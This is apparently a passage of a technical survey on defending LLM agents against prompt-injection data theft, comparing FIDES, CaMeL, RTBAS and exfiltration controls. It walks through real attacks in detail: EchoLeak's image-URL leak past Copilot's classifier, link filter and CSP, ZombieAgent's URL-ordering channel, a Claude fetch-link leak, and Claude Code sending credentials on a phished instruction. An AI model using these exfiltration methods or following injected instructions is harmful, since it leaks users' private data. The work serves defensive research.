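Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, each describing an attacker's goal. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same suite, and used an attack designed for an attacker who knows which tools the agent has.

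With GPT-4o, a basic planner that adds all tool results to the conversation allowed 152 genuine successful injections. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies switched off, because its model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With policies switched on, no planner allowed any. A simpler planner that never opened its variables allowed none even without policies, but it could complete fewer tasks.

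The count of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three against FIDES with policies, but the researchers rejected them after inspecting the results by hand. Across all the planners, they excluded tool calls that a policy had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that only changed the text of a reply. Excluding blocked calls makes sense, but excluding the other two means the zero shows only that no attack broke the policies. An attacker could still have achieved something through an allowed action or a changed reply.

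The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data would not know which fields attacks would use.

The table shows the average percentage of user tasks that each planner completed when there was no attack.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
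| GPT-4o, basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic, no policies | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic, with policies | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, no policies | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
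| o1, FIDES, with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

When both planners enforced policies, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 more with o1. But with o1, FIDES with policies completed fewer tasks than an unprotected basic planner: 5.5 points fewer in the workspace suite, 14 in travel, 40 in banking and about 33 in Slack.

Banking suffered because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Prompt injections rely on the same behavior, and a genuine bill can carry the same label as an attacker's version. Travel suffered less because many of its tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted data.

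These 2025 results come from models that newer ones have since replaced, so the 152 injections are a poor guide to how often a current model would obey such instructions. The zero should hold up better with newer models, since it depends on code refusing the calls rather than on the model resisting the instructions. The tests did not use the restricted answer types, so they provide no evidence about how those work in practice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the FIDES paper as not yet peer reviewed.

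CaMeL's policies still reduce task completion with newer models. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. Their own system completed 36 of 48 with its checks always on, partly because its model can decide, before seeing any outside data, to treat certain untrusted values as trusted. Such exceptions weaken the protection, though the system resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models.

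### Counting the approvals a person must give

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues, including several of FIDES's developers, argued that task completion is an incomplete measure. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask a person to approve actions with serious consequences. An agent with labels can act without asking when an action satisfies its policy. The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed and how many tasks it completed without any.

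PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Before opening a hidden variable, the model has to explain why it needs to. It can also ask the user to endorse the data, which means accepting it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs for the assistant, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

With GPT-5, the agents performed as follows on AgentDojo:

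| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

By this measure, labels helped even the basic agent, which needed fewer approvals to complete the same tasks. PRUDENTIA's advantage depended on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also cost more to run, averaging 3.9 cents per task with GPT-4o in the banking suite, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES, although the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

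The figures are based on the assumption that people approve harmless requests and reject attacks. Endorsement makes a mistake more serious, because a user who endorses an email containing hidden instructions makes those instructions trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues leave to future work the design of an approval screen that an attacker cannot manipulate.

### What someone still has to declare

IFC enforces policies at listed sinks but does not discover them. For each tool, someone has to declare what it reads, what it writes and who can observe the effects. If a developer leaves an item out of $R(f)$, the tool's result may receive too permissive a label, and later checks will rely on that label.

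Costa and colleagues assigned policies to 27 of AgentDojo's tools:

| Policy | Number of tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a trusted call | 21 | Send money, change a password, delete a file, reserve a hotel |
| Requires either a permitted flow or a trusted call | 5 | Send an email, post in a Slack channel, create a calendar event |
| Requires both | 1 | Add participants to a calendar event |

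Slack messages show how much these declarations depend on outside knowledge. The obvious observers of a message are the channel's members. If they may all read the data, the message is a permitted flow, and the assistant could send it even after reading a stranger's email. But a link preview can also send data to the linked site, which is not on the list of members. The researchers had to know this to add the condition that a message with an untrusted link is not a permitted flow.

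Even with this condition, the policy appears to leave a gap. A message that fails the permitted flow rule can still go out if the call is trusted, and the test for a trusted call ignores the labels on the arguments. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to post the Harbour summary in a Slack channel. The stranger's email could make the quarantined model put confidential details into a link in `#summary`. The policy would allow the message because Dana's request led to the call, and a link preview could then send the details out. Costa and colleagues do not report such an attack, but it follows from the published rules. Requiring the message to pass both the flow rule and the trust test would stop it, but Dana could then no longer choose to share a document with someone outside its original readers.

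Several tools that only read data, such as the ones that list Slack channels and fetch hotel reviews, have no policy in the list. Omitting a policy would be risky for the workplace assistant's web search, which its team regards as harmless. The search engine receives every query, so someone has to declare it as an observer. In a second benchmark, where an agent uses simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, Kolluri and colleagues similarly left scrolling and hovering unchecked because they assumed an attacker could not manipulate what those actions do.

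*PACE* (2026) considers products in which an attacker can write the tool descriptions that the planner reads. FIDES assumes these descriptions are trustworthy, so its labels would not flag a malicious one.

The company would also have to add checks outside the planning loop. FIDES normally checks policies just before tool calls, but only three of the twelve flows in the workplace assistant's inventory begin with a tool call. The company would need separate checks in the code for writing memory notes, sending notifications and exporting files, and it would have to store the labels with the data.

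In the complaint summary example, the assistant's developers might reasonably declare that only support staff can read the database where it saves the summaries. Every check would pass despite this mistake, and the ticketing system would keep emailing the text to customers. To declare the right readers, the developers would have to know what the ticketing system does, which their diagram left out.

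### Secrets that affect what the agent does

A flow is explicit when a program copies data, or something derived from it, into a message. It is implicit when the data affects what the program does and an observer can infer something about the data from the action. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to cancel a hotel booking if her manager has approved her medical leave. The hotel could learn something about the leave from the cancellation, even if the message does not mention the leave.

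FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers only explicit flows. Let $g$ be the combined effect on stored data of the steps that an agent takes in a particular run. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two starting states with the same public data but possibly different secrets, written $d_1 =_L d_2$. Explicit secrecy requires that:

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

If the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets cannot change the public results. This guarantee does not cover which steps the agent chooses, or signals such as the timing of a request or the size of a network packet.

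A stronger property, non-interference, would cover the choice of steps. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because the agent could make almost no publicly visible tool calls after reading a secret. Their compromise seems reasonable for an assistant that makes a few calls per request, but it is harder to defend if an observer can watch many requests, since small disclosures can add up. Garby and colleagues also object that a reviewer cannot tell from a single run whether a value that passed through one of FIDES's exceptions was harmless or a leak.

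CaMeL catches some implicit flows. If a program sends an email only when a customer's secret balance is high, the interpreter labels the decision to send it as secret and can block the email. But Garby and colleagues found a way around this. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. A later step can then send an email based on the variable, which reveals that the balance is high.

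CaMeL can also retry a program after a failure, and its retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a series of attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. Both leaks require a program with the right structure, and CaMeL's privileged model writes its program without reading untrusted data. The leaks therefore show that the guarantee has gaps, but not that an attack would be easy.

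Garby and colleagues' language closes the gap at the skipped branch by stopping a program before it changes a public conversation based on a secret. They have machine-checked proofs for the language and its interpreter. The proofs don't rule out a secret affecting whether a program finishes, which an observer may be able to see.

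## Closing channels by default instead of listing them

A developer using FIDES has to declare who can observe each tool's effects, and one wrong declaration can leak data. Some security practitioners think a design should not depend on that much knowledge. They would block every outbound channel by default and open only the ones the product needs, so that a channel nobody thought of stays closed.

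### The argument for starting closed

Simon Willison argues that stealing data by prompt injection requires a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The workplace assistant would be of little use without the employee's mail, and strangers' text can reach the assistant by many routes. Willison considers the way to send data out generally the easiest to remove.

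He also rejects defences that work most of the time. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade," he writes, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

A test at Anthropic supports blocking the destination instead of judging the request. InfoQ (2026) reports that a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Since the instruction came from the user, a filter looking for injected text would have found none. FIDES treats the user's request as trusted, so a policy that required only a trusted call would also have allowed it. A network rule that refuses the outside address blocks the transfer regardless of who requested it.

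Inspecting what the assistant writes is also unreliable. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the titles and snippets that an agent sees when it previews a web address. The agent sent out private data in about 89% of 480 runs, even when its reply to the user looked harmless. Splitting the data across several requests got past a check that examined each request separately. They used a small model, so the success rate is weak evidence about current products, but a better model would not improve the check.

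### What each measure stops

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Show replies as plain text | Automatic image requests, clickable links, scripts | Other software that turns an address back into a link |
| Load images through a proxy | The image's host sees the user's network address or cookies | Data in the image's address, unless the proxy serves only approved images |
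| Content security policy | The browser loads content from unlisted hosts | Clicks on links, other clients, misuse of listed hosts |
| Allowlist of hosts for tools and code | Requests to every other host | Misuse of listed hosts |
| No network access | Direct requests from the isolated program | Files and messages that another program forwards later |
| Fetch only addresses that the user or a search supplied | Addresses that the model writes to carry data | The choice of which address to fetch |

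Plain text is the simplest of these, but it protects only the first program that displays the reply. Chat apps may still fetch a preview of any URL in the reply. PromptArmor, a security company, found that the OpenClaw agent was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram.

A content security policy (CSP) is a rule that a website sends to the browser along with a page. The company could send this one with the workplace assistant's page:

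```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; script-src 'self';
  style-src 'self'; connect-src 'self'; img-src 'self'
```

The first part blocks all outside content. The others let the page load scripts, styles, data and images from its own host. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft used such a policy in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from loading images.

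For agents that run programs, the usual control is a proxy that all network traffic must pass through. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox restricts which domains a program can contact and prompts the user about new ones. Docker's *Policies* describes a choice of starting points for its sandboxes. "Locked Down" permits nothing until the user adds a rule, while "Balanced" already permits traffic to AI providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries.

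Each of these controls covers only one program. The CSP protects the web page, the proxy protects the sandbox, and the phone app needs its own rule. A team therefore still needs a list of the programs that can make requests, but it doesn't need the much longer list of everything each program might do with a piece of text.

### The choice of address can carry data

Many of the leaks in the catalogue worked because the model wrote an address containing private data. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by forbidding their models to write addresses. After the earlier ShadowLeak attack, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them. Under a similar rule in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could fetch an address only if it had already appeared in a user's message, a tool's result, a search result or a page fetched earlier.

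Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researchers got around the first of these rules. They sent an email that contained a set of complete URLs and hidden instructions. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, ChatGPT opened URLs from the set in an order that spelled out private data. It did not alter any of the URLs, so it did not break the rule. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so a CSP in the user's browser could not block them.

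Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but does not say how many attempts it made. It also sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the bug bounty service that handled the report also reproduced the attack.

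Claude's web_fetch tool had a similar hole. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul built a site whose pages contained further links, one for each letter. Claude could follow them because they appeared in a page it had already fetched. Paul learned the user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude chose. Anthropic told him it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

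Both attacks rely on the same principle. Someone who can see which of $n$ permitted addresses an agent requests learns up to $\log_2 n$ bits from that request, just as a choice among $n$ fixed answers limits what the quarantined model can pass on in FIDES. Over $k$ requests, the total is at most:

$$k \log_2 n$$

With 27 addresses, one for each letter and one for a space, each request carries up to $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ bits, or a single character. In a blog post on the Claude case, dyb calculates that 30 fetches could carry about 143 bits. That is 30 characters, enough for a person's name and city.

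By this formula, limiting the number of fetches is more effective than limiting the number of addresses. Going from 27 addresses to a thousand only about doubles what each fetch can carry, to 10 bits, but every doubling of the number of fetches doubles the total. Anthropic's tool has an optional cap on fetches, and its documentation from before the fix lists no default limit. A cap of five would hold an attacker with 27 addresses to about 24 bits. This is too little for most passwords but enough to reveal the answers to more than twenty yes/no questions, including whether an employee is on medical leave. The cap also applies separately to each request to the model, so the total over a long conversation could exceed it.

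OpenAI responded by restricting where the addresses come from. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), a repost of a news report, explains that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a public index or the user supplied it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) says that a crawler with no access to users' conversations builds the index. An address already on the public web is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT either tries a different site or shows the user a warning.

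This makes it hard to put data into an address, but the choice of which address to visit can still reveal something. Embrace The Red notes that someone with a large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. It suggests that ChatGPT should refuse to visit the same address twice in a session, or should answer the second request from a stored copy. With 27 addresses, each usable only once, a session could leak at most about 95 bits. More indexed pages would raise that limit.

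These two cases complicate the argument for closing channels by default, but they do not refute it. The sink in Claude was already known, since Anthropic's documentation had listed earlier fetch results among the permitted sources since September 2025, ten months before Willison wrote about the hole. When the tool came out, Willison (2025) had pointed to two other entries on the same list, user messages and tool results, because applications often paste strangers' text into both. Anthropic has since added an option to exclude addresses that appear only in the results of the developer's own tools.

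### Examining the exceptions

Closing channels by default gives a team a known list of exceptions in place of an unknown list of sinks. The team can read that list in full, but it has to find out what each entry allows. In each case below, the product had a list of permitted hosts, and data left through one of them. Willison's notes cover the first four cases, and Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, a vulnerability database entry, covers the last.

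| Product | What it permitted | Why that was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman's mail assistant | Images from docs.google.com | Google Forms on that host saves data from a requested address |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Images from a Salesforce content domain | The domain had expired, and researchers registered it |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own API | An attacker can supply their own key and receive uploaded files |
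| Google Antigravity | webhook.site, among others | Anyone can use the site to record incoming requests |
| Claude Code | All of huggingface.co | Outsiders control some of the repositories there |

Most of these hosts belong to reputable companies, so a review that considers only reputation would have approved them, even though strangers can also open accounts there. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same use of Anthropic's API in Claude's Code Interpreter, whose default network setting permitted only "package managers". A developer who read that setting would have had little reason to expect that files could leave through Anthropic's API.

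PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives questions that would have caught most of these problems. A reviewer should check whether an outsider can get an address on the host, submit data with their own credentials, or create a form or repository that receives the data. Package registries and code hosts fail this test, although coding agents often need them. PromptArmor also warns against wildcards. For instance, a rule that permits every address ending in amazonaws.com also permits storage an attacker rented from Amazon.

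The reviewer also has to check whether a permitted destination passes data on. Some trusted sites redirect visitors to any address in the link, so OpenAI warns that checking only the first domain is not enough. The Microsoft services that forwarded EchoLeak's request had a similar weakness. Even email sent to the user's own inbox can pass data on later. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send such email without approval, and Willison reports that the messages could contain external images, which leaked data when the user opened a message.

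OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* similarly advises administrators to let the assistant write to a connected app only if they are confident that everyone who can see the result is someone they trust. The workplace assistant's developers did not know who saw the complaint summaries. If their database had blocked all programs from reading the summaries without permission, the ticketing team would have had to request access, which would have raised the question of who would see them.

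### What users give up

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT, is the clearest example of a large product closing its outward channels. When it is on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date or missing. It cannot download files or retrieve images from the web, and it may not display images in ordinary replies. Agent mode and deep research, which reads many sources to write a report, are unavailable. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful.

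The mode does not close every channel, either. It leaves network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, unchanged, and it does not automatically switch off connected apps in managed workspaces. OpenAI says data could still leave through those apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques.

Smaller restrictions also cause problems. Anthropic's *Network requirements* warns that on a network with a fixed list of hosts, Claude will fail to retrieve the full text of some scientific articles, because the free copies are spread over many sites. Adding hosts one at a time solves this slowly. Asking the user each time is quicker, but OpenAI worries that frequent warnings train people to click through them. Plain text replies would remove the links that employees use to check the assistant's sources.

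Closing the network also does little to prevent harms inside the product. Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged, and instructions in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer. The company could close internal channels by default too, blocking all memory notes and automatic tickets until someone approves a particular use. Support staff would then have to open tickets by hand, at least for complaints from strangers, which are probably most complaints.

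A user who needs a missing feature can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This makes the mode easier to use, but a chat that needs the live web is more likely to load a page that an attacker wrote.

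## Does the reply to the user count as an effect?

FIDES checks its policies before tool calls but not before it shows the user a reply. Costa and colleagues treat replies as "inconsequential" by default. EchoLeak is the main reason to doubt this default, because in that attack data left Copilot through a reply.

Costa and colleagues note that a developer can change the default by running the check immediately after the planner chooses its next action, so that it covers model queries and replies as well as tool calls.

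### Why FIDES lets replies through

The user is usually entitled to read the data. If the workplace assistant searches Dana's mail with Dana's own access rights, its reply can't reveal anything to her that she couldn't have opened herself. Costa and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot observe the model's responses directly, in which case an attacker learns nothing when Dana is shown a reply.

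Checking the integrity of replies, by allowing only trusted text in them, would also block much of what users ask for, such as a summary of a stranger's email. In one AgentDojo attack, hidden instructions make a travel assistant praise a place the attacker has chosen. Costa and colleagues don't defend against this attack because it neither changes the steps the planner takes nor reveals confidential data. They add that accepting only text from trusted sources would prevent it but could make the assistant much less useful. The praise is still labeled untrusted, and they suggest that an application could show the user this label or block the text.

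FIDES can also leave untrusted text out of a reply. In one example from the paper, a user asks about a hotel's reviews, and the assistant's reply contains the name of the variable that holds the summary instead of the summary itself. Most developers would want to show the summary, since the user asked for it.

These are good reasons to show untrusted text to a person. The text can still mislead someone, but so can the stranger's original email.

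### The program that displays the reply

The user reads the reply in a client, such as a browser or phone app, which may contact other computers while displaying it. Microsoft (2025) lists this among the ways to steal data by prompt injection and gives the automatic loading of images as its example.

The policies that Costa and colleagues tested already guard against a similar leak in emails and Slack messages, where an untrusted link fails the permitted flow rule. The default settings don't check the same link when the assistant puts it in a reply. This difference is hard to justify if the user's client handles links and images the same way a mail program or Slack does.

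### How EchoLeak got past three controls

Only employees can open Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it draws on their email, files and Teams chats, and anyone can email an employee. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers at Aim Security exploited this. They sent a long email covering several common workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it when an employee asked about one of them. Copilot then put the email in the same prompt as the company's internal material. Instructions in the email led the model to pick out sensitive information and write it into an image URL.

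Microsoft used a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model. The researchers wrote their instructions as a request to the employee who received the email and never mentioned an AI system. Ordinary office emails also make requests, so the classifier had little basis for telling this one apart.

A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. In Markdown, an author can write a link's address beside its text or on a separate line. The filter caught only addresses beside the text, so the client could still display links that used the other form. An attacker could exploit this gap if the employee clicked a link. The same gap existed for images, which browsers request without a click.

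The page's content security policy (CSP) stopped the browser from requesting an image directly from the attacker's server. But it allowed images from many Microsoft hosts, including any address under SharePoint or Teams, so the researchers looked for a service there that would fetch an outside address on request. The one they found in SharePoint worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but one in Teams needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address.

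The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer showed the employee that an outsider had influenced it. An "untrusted" label beside the answer, as Costa and colleagues suggest, would have alerted the employee, but only after the browser had sent the request.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak*, Microsoft began repairs in April, fixed the flaw on its own servers in May with no action needed from customers, and published an advisory on 11 June.

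Public accounts give few details of the fix. *EchoLeak* reports that Copilot now removes embedded images, and links whose addresses are listed separately, from outside content before the model reads it. This probably isn't the whole fix, because a model can write an image reference even if the email doesn't contain one. Neither Ravia nor *EchoLeak* says whether Microsoft changed the Teams service.

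Aim sold protection against such attacks, and Ravia gives no success rate. But Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the flaw, and Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products".

Microsoft prefers what it calls deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, to classifiers, which only make success less likely. The link filter and the CSP were both deterministic, but they failed because the filter omitted a notation and the CSP allowed a host that forwarded requests. A label check on replies could fail in the same way if someone declared the wrong readers.

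*EchoLeak* rates eight possible defences against the leak. It expects four to stop a leak that needs no click: an allowlist of addresses, a stricter CSP, an image proxy that accepts only signed addresses, and human review. The first three control which hosts the client can contact, which supports checking the reply where it is displayed. The ratings are only reasoned guesses, because the study included no experiments. One rating also conflicts with the paper's text, which says that keeping outsiders' email out of answers about internal projects would defeat the attack, while the table rates a similar defence as a failure.

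With its default settings, FIDES might not have stopped this attack. It would have hidden the outsider's email from the planner's model, but the quarantined model might have had to read the email and internal documents together to answer a question that drew on both. The email's instructions could then have made the quarantined model write the image reference into its answer. If the application displayed that answer, the data would have left without a tool call, and so without a check. Costa and colleagues did not test such a case.

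### Who can read a reply

The permitted flow rule, which FIDES applies to tool calls, could also cover replies if the company decided who counts as a recipient. The version below extends the rule in this way, but Costa and colleagues neither propose nor test this extension.

The readers of a reply are the user and every host that the client contacts without a click. Let $S$ be the set of readers that the reply's label permits, and let $H(c)$ be the set of hosts that client $c$ may contact by itself. The application may show the reply in that client only if:

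$$\{\text{user}\} \cup H(c) \subseteq S$$

If a host forwards requests, as the Teams service did, then $H(c)$ must also include every host it might forward them to.

Suppose Alice asks the workplace assistant to summarise an email that only she and Bob may read, so $S = \{\text{Alice}, \text{Bob}\}$. The answer depends on where she reads the summary:

| Client | Readers of the reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
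| Plain text display | Alice | Allowed |
| Web page that loads images from any host | Alice and anyone with a server | Refused |
| Web page that loads images only from a company host | Alice and the company host | Allowed only if the company makes the host a permitted reader |
| The same page, but the company host fetches any address on request | Alice and anyone with a server | Refused |
| The restricted web page, plus a phone app that loads images from any host | Alice and anyone with a server | Refused |

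An allowlist alone does not satisfy the rule, because the company's image host is not one of the email's permitted readers. The company could reasonably add the host to those readers if the host serves only a fixed set of images and the people who can read its logs already run the mail server.

The phone app matters even if Alice asks her question on the web page, because she may open the same conversation on her phone an hour later. The server therefore has to account for every host that any of her clients might contact.

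A single client may also display text in several ways. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, found that one agent's built-in diagram tool could fetch an external image without the user's approval. The set $H(c)$ has to include every host that such a tool can contact.

When the rule refuses a reply, the application can still answer Alice by removing the images or sending plain text, which leaves her as the only reader. The summary is still untrusted, but she can read it. This largely answers the worry that checking replies would stop the assistant from summarising email, although Alice might lose a useful chart.

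A more permissive rule would check each reply and block it only if it contained an image from a host outside $S$. This would block fewer replies, but the check would have to recognise every notation that the client renders as an image, which Copilot's link filter failed to do. Counting every host that the client can contact is safer, whatever the reply appears to contain.

Neither version covers links, because a link sends nothing until the user clicks it. Both would therefore have allowed the form of EchoLeak that needed a click. A cautious company could also treat the hosts behind untrusted links as readers.

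The published FIDES planner replaces variable names with the real data in tool calls, but not in the final reply. If the web page filled in Alice's summary afterwards, a check on the planner's action would examine only a variable name labeled trusted and public, and would let the reply through. An application that adds the check to FIDES therefore has to fill in the text, then check the label on the result, before the client displays any part of the reply.

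The check would also apply to model queries if it were moved as Costa and colleagues suggest. When an outside provider runs the model, the company would then have to declare that provider as a reader of everything in the prompt.

The default is still defensible if none of a product's clients contacts another host without a click. $H(c)$ is then empty, so a reply to a permitted user always passes, and skipping the check is safe and simpler. But the developer has to confirm this for every client, and the workplace assistant's phone app would not meet the condition.

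### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark could measure how much this matters in practice by opening each reply in a real client and recording the client's requests. A request would count as a leak if it carried private data to a host not permitted to read it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which instead judges each run with functions that inspect the model's output and the simulated applications, such as an inbox or a bank account (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). For example, a function may check whether the agent sent an email or transferred money (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

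These functions can check a reply for particular words, such as praise for the attacker's chosen place, but AgentDojo has no client to display the reply. If an agent put Dana's mail in an image URL, the simulated inbox would not change and no request would be sent. The finding that no attack broke FIDES's policies is therefore not evidence about leaks through a client.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) gives an agent a fake secret and counts a leak if the agent posts it to an untrusted host or includes it in a reply. This treats replies as effects, but it is too broad for the rule above because Alice may read her own secrets. It also doesn't test whether a client would pass the secret to anyone else.

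*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) comes closer to EchoLeak with a test of whether hidden instructions can make an agent write a report containing an image link with the user's details in the URL. An agent scores 0.5 if it includes the link but does not fill in the details. The tested agent included a section with the requested links. But the score depends on the report's text, so it would be the same whether or not the reader's client loads images.

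Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, ran a server that recorded the network requests their agent sent to the attacker. Checks on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks, which is good evidence for measuring traffic as well as text. However, the agent sent the data with a web request tool, so a check on tool calls could have covered those requests.

A suitable benchmark would combine these last two approaches. It would try to make an agent write an image reference containing private data, open the reply in several clients, and record what reached the image's host. FIDES's developers would have a strong reason to check replies if many ordinary clients leaked data under its default settings. If only a few did, fixing those clients might be enough.

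The benchmark should also measure what users lose when an application removes images from replies. AgentDojo's current functions measure this poorly, because an answer could lose its only chart and still get a full score for its text.

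## Can data be followed through the model?

A check at a sink compares the text's label with a policy, so it fails if the label is wrong. The right label depends on which inputs shaped the text. The sink inventory records where the text goes but not which inputs shaped it, and the model doesn't return a record of them either.

### Label creep

FIDES takes the cautious approach of giving the model's answer the combined labels of everything in the prompt. *SPA* (2026) describes a newer system that does the same for each step of an agent's plan and adds the labels of any data that determined whether the step runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through models an open problem and argues that, for now, developers can assume only that the model's output carries the combined label.

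The cautious approach catches every dependency on the prompt, but it causes *label creep*, in which restrictive labels spread to data that did not depend on the labelled input. Suppose Dana uses a version of the workplace assistant that keeps everything in one conversation. She asks it to summarise an outside newsletter, then asks about her salary, then asks it to book a meeting room for Thursday at ten.

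| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers | Needed for the booking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a room | Trusted | Anyone | Yes |
| Outside newsletter | Untrusted | Anyone | No |
| Salary file | Trusted | Dana, HR | No |
| **Booking, with all labels combined** | Untrusted | Dana, HR | |
| **Booking, with only the needed labels** | Trusted | Anyone | |

If the booking tool requires a trusted call and every colleague can see the room calendar, the combined label fails both of FIDES's rules. The booking is harmless, but the assistant has to refuse it or ask Dana to approve it. Later requests in the same conversation will have the same problem. FIDES can reduce this problem by hiding the newsletter and the salary file in variables, but only until the model opens them.

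### Hiding what the answer does not need

Permissive methods combine only the labels of the inputs that influenced the output. Costa and colleagues describe an early one, which Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024. It finds the inputs that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those inputs alone. The new response is about as useful as the original and can carry a less restrictive label.

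Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *RTBAS* that finding those inputs takes 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six security levels, even with an optimised version of Siddiqui's method. They also object that the method labels only responses, which makes it unsuitable for agents that call tools.

RTBAS selects the inputs in one step. Before the agent writes its next message, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the message needs. RTBAS combines the labels on those parts, hides everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one, and lets the model write. If the resulting tool call breaks the policy, RTBAS asks the user to confirm it.

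Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses another language model as a judge that reads the conversation, with its parts numbered, and lists the relevant ones. The other has the agent draft its message, then uses a small open model to measure how strongly the draft depends on each part. The second screener classified 81% of its test examples correctly.

That accuracy is less alarming here than in most security checks because a mistake mainly makes the answer worse. If the screener overlooks an email that Dana's booking depends on, the program hides the email and the assistant may book the wrong room. The label is still correct, because the model wrote the final call without the email in its input.

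An attacker may still have a little influence, because the screener reads the untrusted text. With two integrity labels and two confidentiality labels, hostile text could at most affect which of four versions of the conversation the model sees. That is too little influence to carry a new instruction, but an attacker could use it to hide a file the task needs.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Task completion under attack fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with the other screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the other screener. In the Slack suite, the agent completed only 22% and 33% of tasks, respectively, largely because many of them require acting on an untrusted web page. Better screening would not help with those tasks, because the action depends on the page.

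Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tests of accidental privacy leaks. RTBAS required unnecessary confirmation in 8% of them with the judge and 16% with the other screener, compared with 30% for a system that requires confirmation before every tool call. In the banking suite, both versions roughly doubled the cost and running time.

### What Sightline measures

Sightline examines a finished call and estimates which inputs reached the answer, without changing the output. Xu and colleagues count an input as reaching the answer if the answer visibly copies it, transforms it or reflects a decision based on it. PRISM uses the same definition.

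The evidence comes from attention, a mechanism inside transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of its layers, components called attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. If an input occupies the set of tokens $S$, the amount that a head reads from it at position $t$ is:

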